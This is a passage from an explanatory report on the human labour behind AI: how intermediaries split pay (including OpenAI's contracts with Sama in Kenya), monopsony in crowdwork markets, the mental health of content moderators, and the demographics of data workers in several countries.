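One or more companies often operate between the client and the worker, each with its own costs and profits. GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Hitachi, employs some of the people who rate Google's AI and gets others through at least seven staffing firms. AWU-CWA and TechEquity suspect that it uses several firms to make them bid against one another. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a client pays $30 an hour, the vendor keeps 30 per cent and a staffing firm keeps 30 per cent of the rest. The worker gets $14.70, less than half of what the client paid. Some of the intermediaries' share pays for work such as recruiting people and checking their answers, but the worker cannot see how much is profit.

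OpenAI's contracts with Sama are a rare case in which both the client's price and the workers' pay became public. Perrigo examined hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviewed four of the workers. In late 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts, worth about $200,000 in total, to have passages about sexual abuse, hate speech and violence labelled. It wanted the labels to train a filter that would detect such text, and later built the filter into ChatGPT. About three dozen people in Kenya labelled the passages.

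OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, of which the workers took home between $1.32 and $2, or 11 to 16 per cent. Most were junior labellers on a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings (about $170) a month, plus a bonus of about $70 because the material was so explicit. With nine-hour shifts, this came to at least $1.32 an hour after tax, or up to $1.44 for those who met every target. Senior workers who checked the labels could earn up to $2 an hour.

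Sama said the $12.50 covered all its costs, including infrastructure and the salaries and benefits of labellers, quality analysts and team leaders. It disputed the reported wages, saying workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax, but would not say which jobs paid the most. OpenAI said Sama was responsible for paying its employees.

Part of the gap covered rent, computers and managers for Sama's Nairobi office, and part was tax on wages, which take-home pay leaves out. Mercor can pay its contractors about two-thirds of its revenue partly because they work at home on their own computers. Sama did not publish a breakdown, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the gap was profit. Leaving taxes aside, an extra dollar an hour would have increased the workers' take-home pay by 50 to 76 per cent and the contract price by only 8 per cent.

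In a statement to the news site Quartz, quoted by BigDATAwire, Sama said it paid $210 to $323 a month, more than double Kenya's minimum wage and well above a living wage (enough for a decent standard of living). A junior labeller's salary and bonus, about $240, fall within that range, so the two accounts largely agree on the monthly amount, but they compare it with different benchmarks. Kenya's minimum wage varies by occupation, and a labeller on $1.32 an hour took home less than the minimum for a Nairobi receptionist, though the receptionist's $1.52 an hour is before tax. Sama's own figures are also hard to reconcile. Someone on $323 a month would make $3.74 an hour only by working about 86 hours a month, or fewer than ten of the nine-hour shifts.

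The work ended eight months early. In February 2022 Sama began a separate pilot project to collect violent and sexual images for OpenAI, and delivered 1,400 of them for $787.50. Some were in a category that OpenAI used for child sexual abuse. Sama said that OpenAI had asked for illegal material only after the project began, while OpenAI said there had been a miscommunication and that it had never wanted or opened such images. Sama then cancelled all its work for OpenAI, including the text contracts. Its managers told some employees that the reason was instead a Time article about the firm's Facebook moderators. OpenAI put the final value of the contracts at about $150,000.

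The cancellation spared the workers further exposure to the material but cost them money. Most moved to other projects without the $70 bonus, which had made up 29 per cent of a junior labeller's salary and bonus, and some lost their jobs. One worker recalled telling the company that the work had been "a way to provide for our families".

### Monopsony power

Competition between workers explains why a requester can offer little, but requesters should also compete for workers, which would raise pay. If a task is worth $1 to a requester who pays 10 cents, a rival could offer 20 cents, attract the workers and still make a large profit. This does not happen if workers hardly respond to higher pay. A requester can then pay less without losing many workers, which economists call monopsony power.

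The elasticity of labour supply, *e*, is the percentage change in the number of workers who accept a job when its pay rises by 1 per cent. If *e* is 0.1, a requester who cuts pay by 10 per cent loses only about 1 per cent of the workers.

Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2018), in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, estimated *e* for Mechanical Turk in two ways. One used data on how quickly workers took more than 600,000 batches of tasks posted between 2014 and 2017. After using machine learning to adjust for differences between the tasks, the researchers found that workers took better-paid batches only slightly faster, which gave an elasticity of about 0.08.

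They also reanalysed five experiments in which researchers had offered randomly chosen workers different pay for the same task. In one, three groups of 600 people could earn 3, 4 or 5 cents for judging whether a product review was positive, and 357, 351 and 371 people accepted, respectively. Raising the pay by two-thirds, from 3 to 5 cents, brought in only 4 per cent more people, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Across all five experiments, the average elasticity was 0.14. In the published version, Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2020) sum up the estimates as "around 0.1".

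From this number, economists can calculate what a requester who wanted the most profit would pay. Let *p* be the marginal product, the value to the requester of one more completed task, and *w* the wage for that task. The requester gains *p* − *w* on each task, and the number of tasks that workers accept is proportional to *w*^*e*. Raising the wage brings in more workers but reduces the gain on every task. Total profit is highest when

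*w* = *p* × *e*/(1 + *e*)

With an elasticity of 0.1, the worker gets 0.1/1.1, or about 9 per cent, of the value of the work, so a task worth $1 would pay about 9 cents. With an elasticity of 1 it would pay 50 cents, and with an elasticity of 10, about 91 cents.

The 9 per cent share is a benchmark, since no one measured what the tasks were worth. At that share, a worker on $1.77 an hour would have produced about $19 of value, which is plausible but does not prove that the share is right. The 2018 paper puts pay at "less than 20%" of productivity. Its model adds the elasticity for attracting workers to a batch to the elasticity for persuading them to continue. If the sum is 0.2, for example, workers get about 17 per cent.

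The formula assumes that each requester offers everyone the same price, knows how workers will respond and sets the most profitable wage. *Appendix for Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, 2018) also assumes that workers are "myopic", meaning that they consider each task without thinking ahead. Real workers remember who paid badly and warn one another on forums, so a requester who cut pay to 9 per cent might find fewer people willing to work for them later. The experiments were too short to capture this. Low pay may also attract careless work or make a large batch take too long to fill.

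Employers do not set wages that precisely. Dube, Manning and Naidu (2019), in *Monopsony and Employer Mis-optimization Explain Why Wages Bunch at Round Numbers*, found that wages, including those in online labour markets, cluster at round figures more than rounding in survey answers can explain. A requester whose most profitable price is 9.1 cents may offer 10. Some requesters deliberately pay more, such as researchers whose funders set a minimum for crowd work. Actual pay could therefore be well above the benchmark, and some requesters on Mechanical Turk did pay more than the minimum wage.

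Requesters had this much power even though thousands of them posted tasks side by side on the same site. Dube and colleagues think the likely reason is that workers found it hard to compare offers. Mechanical Turk showed the price of a task but not how long it would take or whether the requester was likely to approve the work, so workers could not sort the list by hourly pay. Some workers also preferred certain tasks and would do them for less. In one of the five experiments, which asked people to think up uses for a brick, more than half of those offered no pay agreed to do it.

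The estimates apply to small tasks on a single platform, so the 9 per cent figure may not hold for a moderator in Nairobi or a doctor at Mercor. A doctor can earn good money elsewhere and is likely to leave if the rate drops, which makes *e* higher. An annotator at an outsourcing firm may have few other employers, but the firm's client often has more power than the firm to set the price.

The effect of a pay rise depends on whether the market is competitive or a monopsony. If buyers already pay about as much as the work is worth to them, a higher minimum will lead them to buy less. If they pay far less than that, they can pay more and still profit from each task, and the higher rate may attract more workers.

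## How does moderating disturbing material affect workers?

The Kenyan workers who labelled text for OpenAI got a bonus of about $70 a month because the material was so explicit. Moderators report more symptoms of trauma and depression than most people do, but it is hard to find out how often such material makes people ill. Estimates of how many moderators have post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) range from one in 19 to four in five, depending on whom researchers examined and how.

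### What the workers see

Moderators review some harmless material, such as spam, but also hate speech, terrorism, suicide and sexual abuse. In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. About two-thirds had reviewed material involving the physical or sexual abuse of children, and a similar share had reviewed terrorist content. They spent an average of three hours a day on disturbing material.

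Former Facebook moderators in Nairobi describe much longer exposure. They told a psychiatrist that they had to review graphic posts for eight hours in a row, and ten on some days, according to The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*. Odongo (2026), in *The human cost of keeping social media clean*, found in court records that they at first had 70 seconds, and later 50, to read each post, look for violations, make a decision and apply labels. Over eight hours without a break, this change raises the number of posts from about 410 to 576, so a moderator sees 40 per cent more disturbing posts if the mix stays the same.

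Annotators may see fewer images than moderators but have to look at them more closely. Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan labeller, had to zoom in on wounds in crime scene photographs to outline them. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) explains that an AI system needs thousands of these annotated images to learn to write autopsy reports.

Red-teamers try to make a model produce harmful answers so that its developers can prevent them, and they have to come up with disturbing ideas themselves. *When Testing AI Tests Us* describes the job as getting the model to produce something harmful, recording how dangerous it could be and then starting again. Workers suing Scale AI say they had to talk to a chatbot about suicide and murder.

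Filters for social media and chatbots are trained on such labels. To remove videos that glorify violence but keep war reporting, a filter needs labelled videos of both kinds, especially those that are hard to tell apart. Workers may not know that their decisions are used this way. Infosperber's *Facebook und Tiktok* (2026) reports that moderators viewed the worst of social media for years without anyone telling them that they were training AI.

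### The Nairobi diagnoses

The highest estimate comes from a lawsuit against Meta and Sama. In December 2024 a Kenyan law firm filed medical reports on former Facebook moderators as evidence. Ian Kanyanya, the head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, had examined 144 of the moderators and classed 81 per cent of them as having severe PTSD, according to *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (Stockwell, 2024).

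People with PTSD keep reliving a traumatic event, avoid reminders of it and often feel constantly on edge. Under the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, repeated exposure to pictures or video can count as a cause only if it is part of someone's work. The moderators described nightmares, flashbacks and panic attacks. According to Odongo, at least 40 of them were misusing alcohol, drugs or medicines to cope. Kanyanya examined them about a year after they had stopped moderating, so their symptoms were not short-lived.

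A psychiatrist's diagnosis is usually stronger evidence than a questionnaire score, but Kanyanya made these diagnoses for a lawsuit in which each moderator was seeking 50 million shillings (about $390,000) for mental distress. PTSD has no blood test, so a psychiatrist has to rely largely on what people say about their symptoms. The 144 also volunteered from a group of 185 claimants, and moderators who felt ill had more reason to join the lawsuit and ask for an examination.

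Such self-selection is unlikely to explain the whole result. If 81 per cent of 144 people had severe PTSD, there were about 117 cases. Even if none of the other 41 claimants had it, the rate among all 185 would be 63 per cent. Gauthier and colleagues cite research that found up to 8.4 per cent of people in general populations have PTSD in a given year. At that rate, 117 cases would be normal only if about 1,400 people had moderated for Sama in Nairobi between 2019 and 2023. Sama had 260 moderators there when it made them all redundant in 2023. The rate could be ordinary only if staff turnover was very high or many of the diagnoses were wrong.

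The cause is harder to establish than the illness. No one had examined the moderators before they started, and Kanyanya had no comparison group, such as Sama workers who labelled street images. Many claimants had also lost their jobs in a bitter dispute, and some were migrants living far from their families. Kanyanya still concluded that moderation was the primary cause. The moderators' nightmares about particular videos support his conclusion, since losing a job would not cause them.

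Campaigners have claimed more than the diagnoses can support. Martha Dark of Foxglove, a British non-profit that supports the lawsuit, said the work inflicts "lifelong PTSD on almost everyone who moderates it". An examination after one year cannot establish that an illness is lifelong, and people who sue are not typical of everyone who has done the job. Meta declined to comment on the medical reports because of the litigation.

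### Surveys and clinical interviews

For *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, Spence and DeMarco (2025) surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company that serves the entertainment industry. Because the response rate was high, a few unhappy people cannot skew the result much. On a standard ten-question scale, 24.4 per cent had moderate to severe psychological distress, compared with 17.2 per cent in an earlier study of students. The moderators' average score was 10.7 out of 40, more than twice the 4.7 that other researchers found in the general population.

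An earlier survey of moderators put the share with moderate to severe distress at 34.6 per cent, but anonymous volunteers could take it online, and no one could check that they were moderators. The newer figure is more reliable for that company, but it may be too low for moderators in general, because half of the workers it covers saw distressing material once a month or less, and only 29 per cent saw it daily.

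Gauthier and colleagues gave 166 international moderators questionnaires for specific disorders. Of these moderators, 25.9 per cent scored above the cut-off for probable PTSD and 48.5 per cent above the cut-off for probable depression. They also report a PTSD figure of 47.8 per cent, which covers only the 90 people who had experienced a qualifying trauma.

A questionnaire cannot establish a diagnosis, so the researchers also arranged clinical interviews with 45 people in the Seattle area. Nineteen were moderators, and the other 26 labelled ordinary data or worked in technical support. The two groups were similar in age, education and income.

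| Finding | Moderators (19) | Data labellers and technical support (26) |
|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD (questionnaire) | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Current PTSD (interview) | 5.3% | 0% |
| Current mood disorder (interview) | 15.8% | 0% |
| Past major depression (interview) | 57.9% | 26.9% |
| Moderate or severe physical symptoms, such as headaches (questionnaire) | 89.5% | 50.0% |
| Hazardous drinking (questionnaire) | 10.5% | 38.5% |

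Five moderators scored above the questionnaire's cut-off for PTSD, but the interviewers diagnosed it in only one. If the questionnaire overcounted as much in the international group, about 5 per cent of those moderators had PTSD, rather than 26 per cent. Five people are too few to correct the figure reliably, but the difference is a good reason not to read "probable PTSD" as a diagnosis.

The evidence on depression is somewhat stronger, although it too depends on small numbers. Gauthier and colleagues report that moderators were eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder, but this ratio comes from three cases among moderators and none in the comparison group, and the difference had disappeared three months later. The figures for past depression are based on more cases, but some of these people may have been depressed before they became moderators. The researchers write that their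 study does not show that moderation causes mental illness.

The moderators also scored higher for PTSD symptoms than the other group, by a margin statisticians would call very large. Part of the gap comes from the method, because the interviewers rated symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma, which meant all 19 moderators and just one person in the other group. Everyone else counted as zero. The moderators' average was only about 5 on a scale from 0 to 80.

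Microsoft funded the study but had no role in its design or analysis. The low rate of PTSD may have more to do with the moderators' pay and working conditions than with the funding. More than half of the Seattle moderators earned at least $90,000 a year, nearly all of them worked in a team, and they spent under five hours a day on disturbing material. The Nairobi moderators say they earned about 21,000 shillings (roughly $160) a month and reviewed disturbing material all day. PTSD could therefore be rare in Seattle and common in Nairobi, though probably less common than among the people who sued.

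Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues (2024), in *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation*, report the case of a moderator with PTSD from a hospital in Barcelona. A single case shows that PTSD can follow this work, but not how often it does.

### Why the work may cause harm

People can learn fear by watching what happens to others. Someone who sees a serious crash on television may start to avoid the junction where it happened. Watching a crash is usually less harmful than being in one, but a moderator may see hundreds of disturbing scenes in a day. The international moderators in the study by Gauthier and colleagues averaged 13 unwanted memories of their work in two weeks.

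How much harm each additional hour does is unclear. Spence and DeMarco found that moderators who saw distressing material every day scored about 4.5 points higher on the 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. But the weekly or monthly group was hardly more distressed than people who saw it even less often. Gauthier and colleagues found no clear link between symptoms and daily hours, perhaps because most of their moderators worked within a narrow range of roughly two to four hours. Neither study provides much evidence about an eight-hour day.

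Disturbing material may do more harm to moderators who have little control over their work. Research on other jobs links depression to the combination of high demands and little freedom in how to meet them, which fits a moderator with 50 seconds per post. One Nairobi worker, who uses the pseudonym Yaro, described feeling like a machine. In both of Gauthier and colleagues' samples, people who thought their employer cared less about staff wellness had more severe depression, though depressed people may also judge their employer more harshly.

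Confidentiality agreements can isolate moderators from people who might help. Odongo reports that many could not discuss the work with family or friends and were unsure how to explain their symptoms to a therapist. Among the international moderators, those who had told fewer people about their job had more severe symptoms of PTSD and depression. The much smaller American sample did not confirm this. An agreement could protect a client's secrets while still allowing a worker to describe a distressing video to a partner or a doctor.

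There is less evidence about insecure employment. Neither study compared moderators on short contracts with those in permanent jobs. Someone who fears dismissal could plausibly keep working while ill, and one Kenyan moderator said supervisors had told people who applied for sick leave to come to the office.

In both of Gauthier and colleagues' samples, the strongest predictor of depression was how often people had negative thoughts such as "I'm a loser". An employer could also cite this to argue that some workers were already vulnerable, but such thoughts are close to being symptoms of depression, so the result is weak evidence of who was vulnerable before taking the job. Even if some people are more vulnerable than others, the employer still decides how much disturbing material workers see.

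### What companies offer and what workers say

Meta says its contracts with outsourcing firms set expectations for counselling, training and pay, and that moderators can blur graphic posts or view them in black and white. However, according to Odongo, the court records describe little professional counselling at Sama's Nairobi office, and some moderators turned to religion instead. They had medical cover of about 50,000 shillings ($390) each, which they considered inadequate. Sama did not respond to Odongo's questions. In 2023 the High Court of Kenya ordered the companies in the lawsuit to provide proper psychiatric and psychological care, according to BHRRC's *Kenya* (2023).

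Scale AI told AFP that it always warns workers about sensitive topics, lets them stop a task at any time, and offers mental health resources and an anonymous hotline. But workers who are paid per task may lose money if they stop. Kanyugi said he had no mental health support while labelling crime scenes.

Even good counselling may not help workers who distrust it. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, the 31 per cent who were at least somewhat worried that the company's wellbeing service was not confidential were more distressed than their colleagues. About two-thirds of the moderators had used the service. Sixty per cent of all respondents said it made them feel valued or heard, but only 40 per cent thought it improved their mental health.

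Compared with moderators who didn't use the counselling service, those who did had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, the distress that comes from witnessing other people's suffering, but about the same general distress. Counselling may still relieve general distress. If the most troubled workers are the most likely to seek help, the service could help them a lot and still leave them as distressed as colleagues who never needed it. Moderation is also not always worse for workers than other jobs. Of the 89 people who had moved to moderation from customer support at the same company, half said their wellbeing had improved.

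### Tests of protective measures

Blurring has some of the best support. *HateBuffer* (2025) describes a tool that showed moderators a blurred image and let them reveal only the parts they needed. Moderators who used it felt less distress. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which blurring or filters reduced negative feelings without making the work less efficient. These studies measured feelings, so they don't show that blurring prevents PTSD over several years. A moderator with 50 seconds to decide may also reveal the whole image at once to save time.

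Developers have proposed many other changes to what moderators see. *AURA* (2024) lists greyscale, muted sound, slower video and covered faces, as well as letting people play Tetris straight after viewing disturbing material. *HateBuffer* alters the text of hateful posts before moderators read them. This may work for obvious abuse, but a moderator sometimes needs the exact wording to tell a threat from a joke.

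In one experiment, researchers tried to distract moderators with cute or awe-inspiring pictures during breaks, but those with more than two years' experience reported more stress. Savio and colleagues cite the explanation that long exposure to disturbing material had worn these moderators down too much for the pictures to help.

Savio and colleagues work for TaskUs, an outsourcing firm, and studied the firm's training programme for moderators. Moderators had paid time during their shifts to practise skills such as calming themselves and managing their thoughts. The researchers surveyed 311 people in their first three months at the company and again about six months later, and surveyed 131 of them a third time after roughly a year in the job. Secondary trauma hardly changed, averaging 21.1, 21.5 and 21.2 on a 10-to-50 scale. Burnout rose slightly, and resilience fell slightly.

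TaskUs presents the stable scores as a sign that the programme may protect people, but the study had no control group. The researchers argue that withholding support from some moderators would be unethical, but they could still compare two programmes, or introduce a new one at different offices at different times. The company also screens applicants for psychological traits, so its moderators may cope better than most even without training.

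More than half of the participants were missing from the third survey, and the study does not report how many had left the company. Based on the published averages, the missing participants had started with a secondary trauma score of about 21.8, compared with 20.2 for those who completed it. If the most distressed moderators quit, the average among those who remain can look stable while the job is harming people. The first survey also came about two months into the job on average, too late to show any harm from the first few weeks.

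Employers can also rotate people between kinds of content or limit their hours. Spence and DeMarco recommend rotation and compulsory breaks, citing research on high-exposure roles. *Wellbeing-Centered UX* (2025) notes that few studies follow moderators over time, so advice often comes from research on emergency dispatchers, journalists and social workers. Gauthier and colleagues want employers to limit time on disturbing material, and call for studies of what happens when a company introduces such a limit. No one can name a safe number of hours until those studies are done, but employers can already conclude that eight consecutive hours is too many.

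### Whether automation leaves people the worst cases

Software can spare people from seeing a disturbing video by removing it without human review, or by blocking copies of a video that a moderator has already judged. But Spence and DeMarco consider the benefit limited so far, because moderators still have to review what the software flags.

With confidence routing, software passes moderators the posts it classifies with the least confidence, which are not necessarily the most graphic. It may automatically remove a gruesome video that clearly breaks the rules, while a moderator gets an ambiguous joke in a language the software handles badly. But software can also take away the spam and other harmless posts that used to give moderators a rest between disturbing ones.

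Software can reduce the total amount of disturbing material that people see while increasing the amount each remaining moderator sees. For example, a website might have 200,000 posts a day to review, of which 10,000 are disturbing. If each moderator reviews 600 posts a day, the site needs about 333 moderators, and each sees 30 disturbing posts. If software then takes over 90 per cent of the harmless posts and 60 per cent of the disturbing ones, people see only 4,000 disturbing posts in total. But at the same workload the site needs only about 38 moderators, and each sees about 104 disturbing posts a day.

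Whether this happens depends on the employer. If the website capped disturbing posts at 30 per person, it would need about 133 moderators for the same work, which is still 200 fewer than before. Companies that turn to AI to save money have a reason to employ only 38. Elton describes how companies such as TikTok are already cutting their teams, but no study has yet measured what individual moderators saw before and after such a change.

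Automation could reduce exposure for red-teamers too, since software can now generate many of the attacks on a model. *AURA* reports concerns about how reliably these tools find harms and how much exposure they prevent. If a tool misses unusual kinds of harm, people will still have to look for them.

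## Why does so much of the work go to marginalised groups?

Five organisers of the African Content Moderators Union helped to write *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*. All five had worked for outsourcing firms that moderate or label content, and have university degrees in subjects such as psychology and international relations. Many other data workers in poorer countries are young and educated, and take the work because better jobs are scarce or local wages are losing their value. Some companies set out to hire refugees or people from slums, but these workers are a small part of the workforce.

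### Who the workers are

Researchers often reach data workers by posting a questionnaire on a platform as a paid task. *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues, 2025) used this method in Argentina, Brazil and Venezuela. *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025) combined it with ten small focus groups. In Madagascar, expensive internet access keeps most people off the platforms, so *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Casilli, Tubaro and colleagues, 2024) surveyed employees of small local companies instead.

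| Country | Survey years | Responses | Women | Under 35 | University degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 2021–22 | 220 | 30% | 71% | 41% |
| Brazil | 2023 | 477 | 64% | 71% | 43% |
| Venezuela | 2021–22 | 214 | 36% | 68% | 63% |
| Egypt | 2024 | 639 | 24% | 74% | about 70% |
| Madagascar | 2021–22 | 296 | under a third | about 90% | about 75% |

These are not random samples, and *Where does AI come from?* (2025), which draws on some of the same fieldwork, warns against strict comparisons between countries. But the surveys in Brazil and Egypt both recruited through Microworkers, so sampling alone is unlikely to explain why the share of women is 64 per cent in Brazil and 24 per cent in Egypt.

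GIZ describes a similarly young and educated workforce, but it did not survey workers. It interviewed 38 experts and held three online consultations, on Africa, South Asia and Southeast Asia. The report is therefore useful on how the industry operates in each region, but weak on numbers. For example, one expert said that most content moderators are women, but the report gives no figure to support this.

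There are hardly any figures on migrants or disabled people doing this work. Cases such as Kauffman's illness and the migrants among the Nairobi moderators cannot show how common either situation is.

Many of the workers are poor despite their education. In Brazil their average household income was $359 a month, almost a third below the national average. In Egypt 47 per cent of their households had less than 8,000 Egyptian pounds (about $169) a month from all sources, little more than one minimum wage. In Argentina, by contrast, half the workers had another job or their own business, and 55 per cent mainly saved what they earned on the platform. "Marginalised" is a fair description of many Brazilian data workers, but not of an Argentine professional who labels images in the evening to build up savings.

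### Degrees and routine tasks

Graduates do much of the crowd work, although its supporters once hoped that splitting it into small tasks would open it to people with few skills. Many of the Venezuelans have degrees in engineering or computing, and most of the Egyptians studied science or a technical subject. Only 81 of 666 Egyptian respondents also had a job that employers usually regard as high-skilled. Some believed that their qualifications reduced their chances of getting tasks, and one asked, "Should I let go of my engineering degree and not mention it?"

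The workers use their skills mostly to get tasks and finish them quickly. Venezuelan workers write bits of code, program keyboard shortcuts and research clients to work out what they want. Tubaro and colleagues call this a "virtual brain drain", because the local economy loses engineers even though they stay in the country.

Clients may also ask for workers with degrees. For *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate computers, a vendor recruited annotators in five countries, 80 per cent of them in India and Nigeria. It generally looked for a bachelor's degree or higher even in its "non-technical" pool, where 40 per cent had engineering degrees. A high share of graduates therefore doesn't prove that they are overqualified for every task. The mismatch is clearest for simple tasks such as reading a sentence aloud or tagging a photograph.

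### Currency collapse in Venezuela

Platforms pay in dollars, which matters most where the local currency is losing value. Venezuela's inflation rate was about 306 per cent in 2022. A fixed wage in bolívars would have lost three-quarters of its value in a year, while a dollar lost very little. For 75 per cent of the Venezuelans in the survey, data work was the main source of income, compared with about a third of the Argentines and Brazilians. More than two-thirds of the Venezuelans spent the money on necessities.

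Tubaro and colleagues write that even the smallest tasks compare favourably with local wages. Their averages make this less certain, since the Venezuelans earned about $70 a month from data work when the average local wage was $138. But some of them did only a few tasks, and many public employees and pensioners lived on much less than the average wage.

The rush to the platforms also weakened the workers' position. On some platforms nearly three-quarters of the workforce was Venezuelan. Workers elsewhere told the researchers that Venezuelans had a reputation for accepting the worst-paid tasks, such as solving captchas (the puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs) for $0.50 to $1.50 per thousand. Some Venezuelans used software to disguise their location and get the better-paid tasks open to people in neighbouring countries.

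Argentina also had a currency crisis, but it drew a different group to the work. In 2022 a dollar bought almost twice as many pesos on the parallel market as at the official rate. To benefit from this gap, workers needed digital wallets, cryptocurrency and contacts who could change money informally. This favoured well-connected young men, who usually kept a local job because the platforms could not offer enough work to replace it.

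### Unemployment and poor local jobs in Egypt

Data work also attracts graduates who cannot find suitable jobs near home. GIZ cites an ILO finding that young people made up 82.9 per cent of India's unemployed in 2022. Graduates can join a platform without experience or family connections.

In Egypt, 83 per cent of respondents said they worked on platforms mainly because they needed the money, and three-quarters relied on it to pay their bills. They earned an average of $59 a month, which Raymond and colleagues compare with Egypt's minimum wage of $147. But the respondents spent only about 12 hours a week on the platforms. Their average of $1.22 an hour was slightly above the national average of $1.01, and at that rate it would take about 120 hours a month to earn the minimum wage. Their main problem may therefore be a lack of steady work. Many respondents' incomes changed drastically from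 month to month.

The Egyptian report is less reliable on trends. Raymond and colleagues write that hourly rates have been "frozen" since 2018, but their older figure, $4.43, comes from a survey covering 75 countries. If it were comparable with their newer figure, pay would have fallen by almost three-quarters rather than stayed the same.

Getting paid can also be difficult. One Egyptian said a platform held his money for 39 days before sending it to PayPal, and that he then had to wait until the following month to receive it. To bring their earnings into Egypt, 120 respondents had used unofficial intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates. Few workers in France or the United States face these problems.

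### Care duties

Parents can do short tasks at home between other duties, which they could not do as delivery riders. In Brazil, almost two-thirds of the women in the survey had children in their care, compared with less than half of the men. The women tended to log on repeatedly for short periods during the day, while the men worked for longer stretches after their main job. Almost two in five of the women had no income apart from data work, compared with about one in five of the men.

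France has a similar pattern. Casilli and colleagues found that most data workers there were women, often with children and a part-time job that did not pay enough. More than a fifth of the French workers lived below the poverty line.

Care duties can also keep women out. In Venezuela so many people compete for tasks that it helps to start before dawn and stay at the computer for hours, which is hard for anyone looking after small children. Only 36 per cent of the Venezuelan workers were women. Raymond and colleagues suggest that worries about online safety and cultural constraints keep Egyptian women away, but they did not test this.

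### Language ties, Kenya and the map of Africa

Someone who moderates posts or checks a chatbot's answers has to understand the client's language, which gives former colonies an advantage. The Philippines was under American rule in the first half of the twentieth century and has many English speakers, so American companies can send moderation there. French start-ups use Madagascar, a former French colony where local firms already ran call centres and entered data for French clients.

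English is widely spoken in Kenya and youth unemployment is high. The government hopes to reduce unemployment among young people by promoting the outsourcing industry. The workers come from very different backgrounds. *In Kenya's slums, they're doing our digital dirty work* (Cockerell, 2025) describes underpaid workers in poor neighbourhoods, while the union organisers are graduates. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Kenyans also work behind sex chatbots.

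The map in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* is the best attempt so far to show where such firms operate. The moderators' union made it with the non-governmental organisation PersonalData.IO and academics in Switzerland. Union members listed the companies they knew, and the team collected details from the companies' websites. Inside knowledge was important because firms change their names and sometimes describe data work as "call centre services".

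Only ten of the map's 17 firms still operate in Africa. They account for all 43 countries, and half of these firms have African headquarters. The map shows where the firms operate, but not how many people in each country do data work, and some of the operations may do other work too. Its staff numbers don't help, because it lists more than 3 million employees for Africashore, which must be a mistake, and 82,000 for Majorel Kenya, which is probably a worldwide total. The map also reflects what union members from East and West Africa happened to know.

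The accompanying survey mainly covers one employer in one country. Of the 66 people who gave their location, 62 were in Kenya, and 48 of the 68 who named an employer had worked for Sama. Most respondents were unemployed when they answered. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a larger group of 134 Kenyan data workers and also found low pay, as well as disparities between men and women. Mophat Okinyi, one of the union organisers, co-wrote both studies, so they are not fully independent.

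### Impact sourcing

In impact sourcing, a company deliberately recruits poor or excluded people and presents the jobs as a social benefit, whereas most platforms accept poor workers without seeking them out. The idea borrows from microfinance, which makes small loans to poor people and also inspired the word "microwork".

In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) studied an impact-sourcing company in Buenos Aires with around 200 data workers, mainly young people from slums and other very poor neighbourhoods. The company gave them regular employment and an office, whereas most of the industry uses contractors. Humans in the Loop, a social enterprise founded in Bulgaria, recruits refugees and other people affected by conflict.

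Impact-sourcing companies can offer a first formal job to someone whose address or legal status puts off other employers. They also sell the work "at very competitive prices", the researchers note, so they combine a social mission with low costs. In Buenos Aires, workers had little say in how to label images, even when their suggestions would have improved the results. Other impact-sourcing companies may treat workers worse, since the researchers chose from those willing to let them in.

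Impact sourcing provides too few jobs to explain why marginalised people do so much data work. Two hundred jobs in Buenos Aires are very few compared with the workforce of a large platform such as Outlier.

### Over-represented, treated worse or sought out

Critics often treat three claims as one, though each needs different evidence. One is that marginalised people are over-represented among data workers. The surveys support this for women outside the formal job market in Brazil and for people on low incomes in France. It is also true globally, since the ILO finds that most of the labour supply now comes from lower-income regions. But the poorest people are largely missing, because platform work requires a device, a decent internet connection and often a foreign language.

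Another claim is that marginalised people get worse treatment for the same task. Large regional pay gaps alone do not prove this. An ILO survey found average earnings of $4.70 an hour in North America and $1.33 in Africa on the same platforms, but clients often reserve the better-paid tasks for North Americans. This exclusion is also unequal treatment, but it is not unequal pay for the same work. GIZ contrasts Americans who earned $15 an hour on work for ChatGPT with Sama's much worse-paid labellers in Kenya, but the Americans may have been doing a different job.

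*GENDIS* (2026) offers a more direct comparison. Nine people in India, Kenya and Nigeria labelled YouTube comments from their own countries for the study. The daily rate was $4.40 in India, $8.60 in Nigeria and between $10.47 and $13.92 in Kenya. An institution set these standard rates by country and by a consultant's level. The Kenyans earned at least twice as much as the Indians for very similar work, though nationality may not explain the whole gap, because the Indian annotators were younger and two were still postgraduate students. The study is unusual mainly because it published its rates. An Egyptian in one of the focus groups claimed that a task paying him $20 would pay $450 overseas, but nobody has checked this.

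The evidence of unequal pay between men and women is weaker. Egyptian women earned 9 per cent less than men on the platforms, but they also spent 9 per cent fewer hours there. In Brazil women earned slightly more, partly because they logged on more often.

The most serious claim is that companies seek people out because they are vulnerable. Casilli and colleagues write that AI producers "tap into pools of disadvantage", and their surveys show that companies benefit from workers' lack of alternatives. But a company that simply looks for the cheapest person who can do the job will often hire someone with no better offer, even if nobody planned it. The vendor for *OSWorld-Pro*, for example, asked for degrees rather than signs of hardship.

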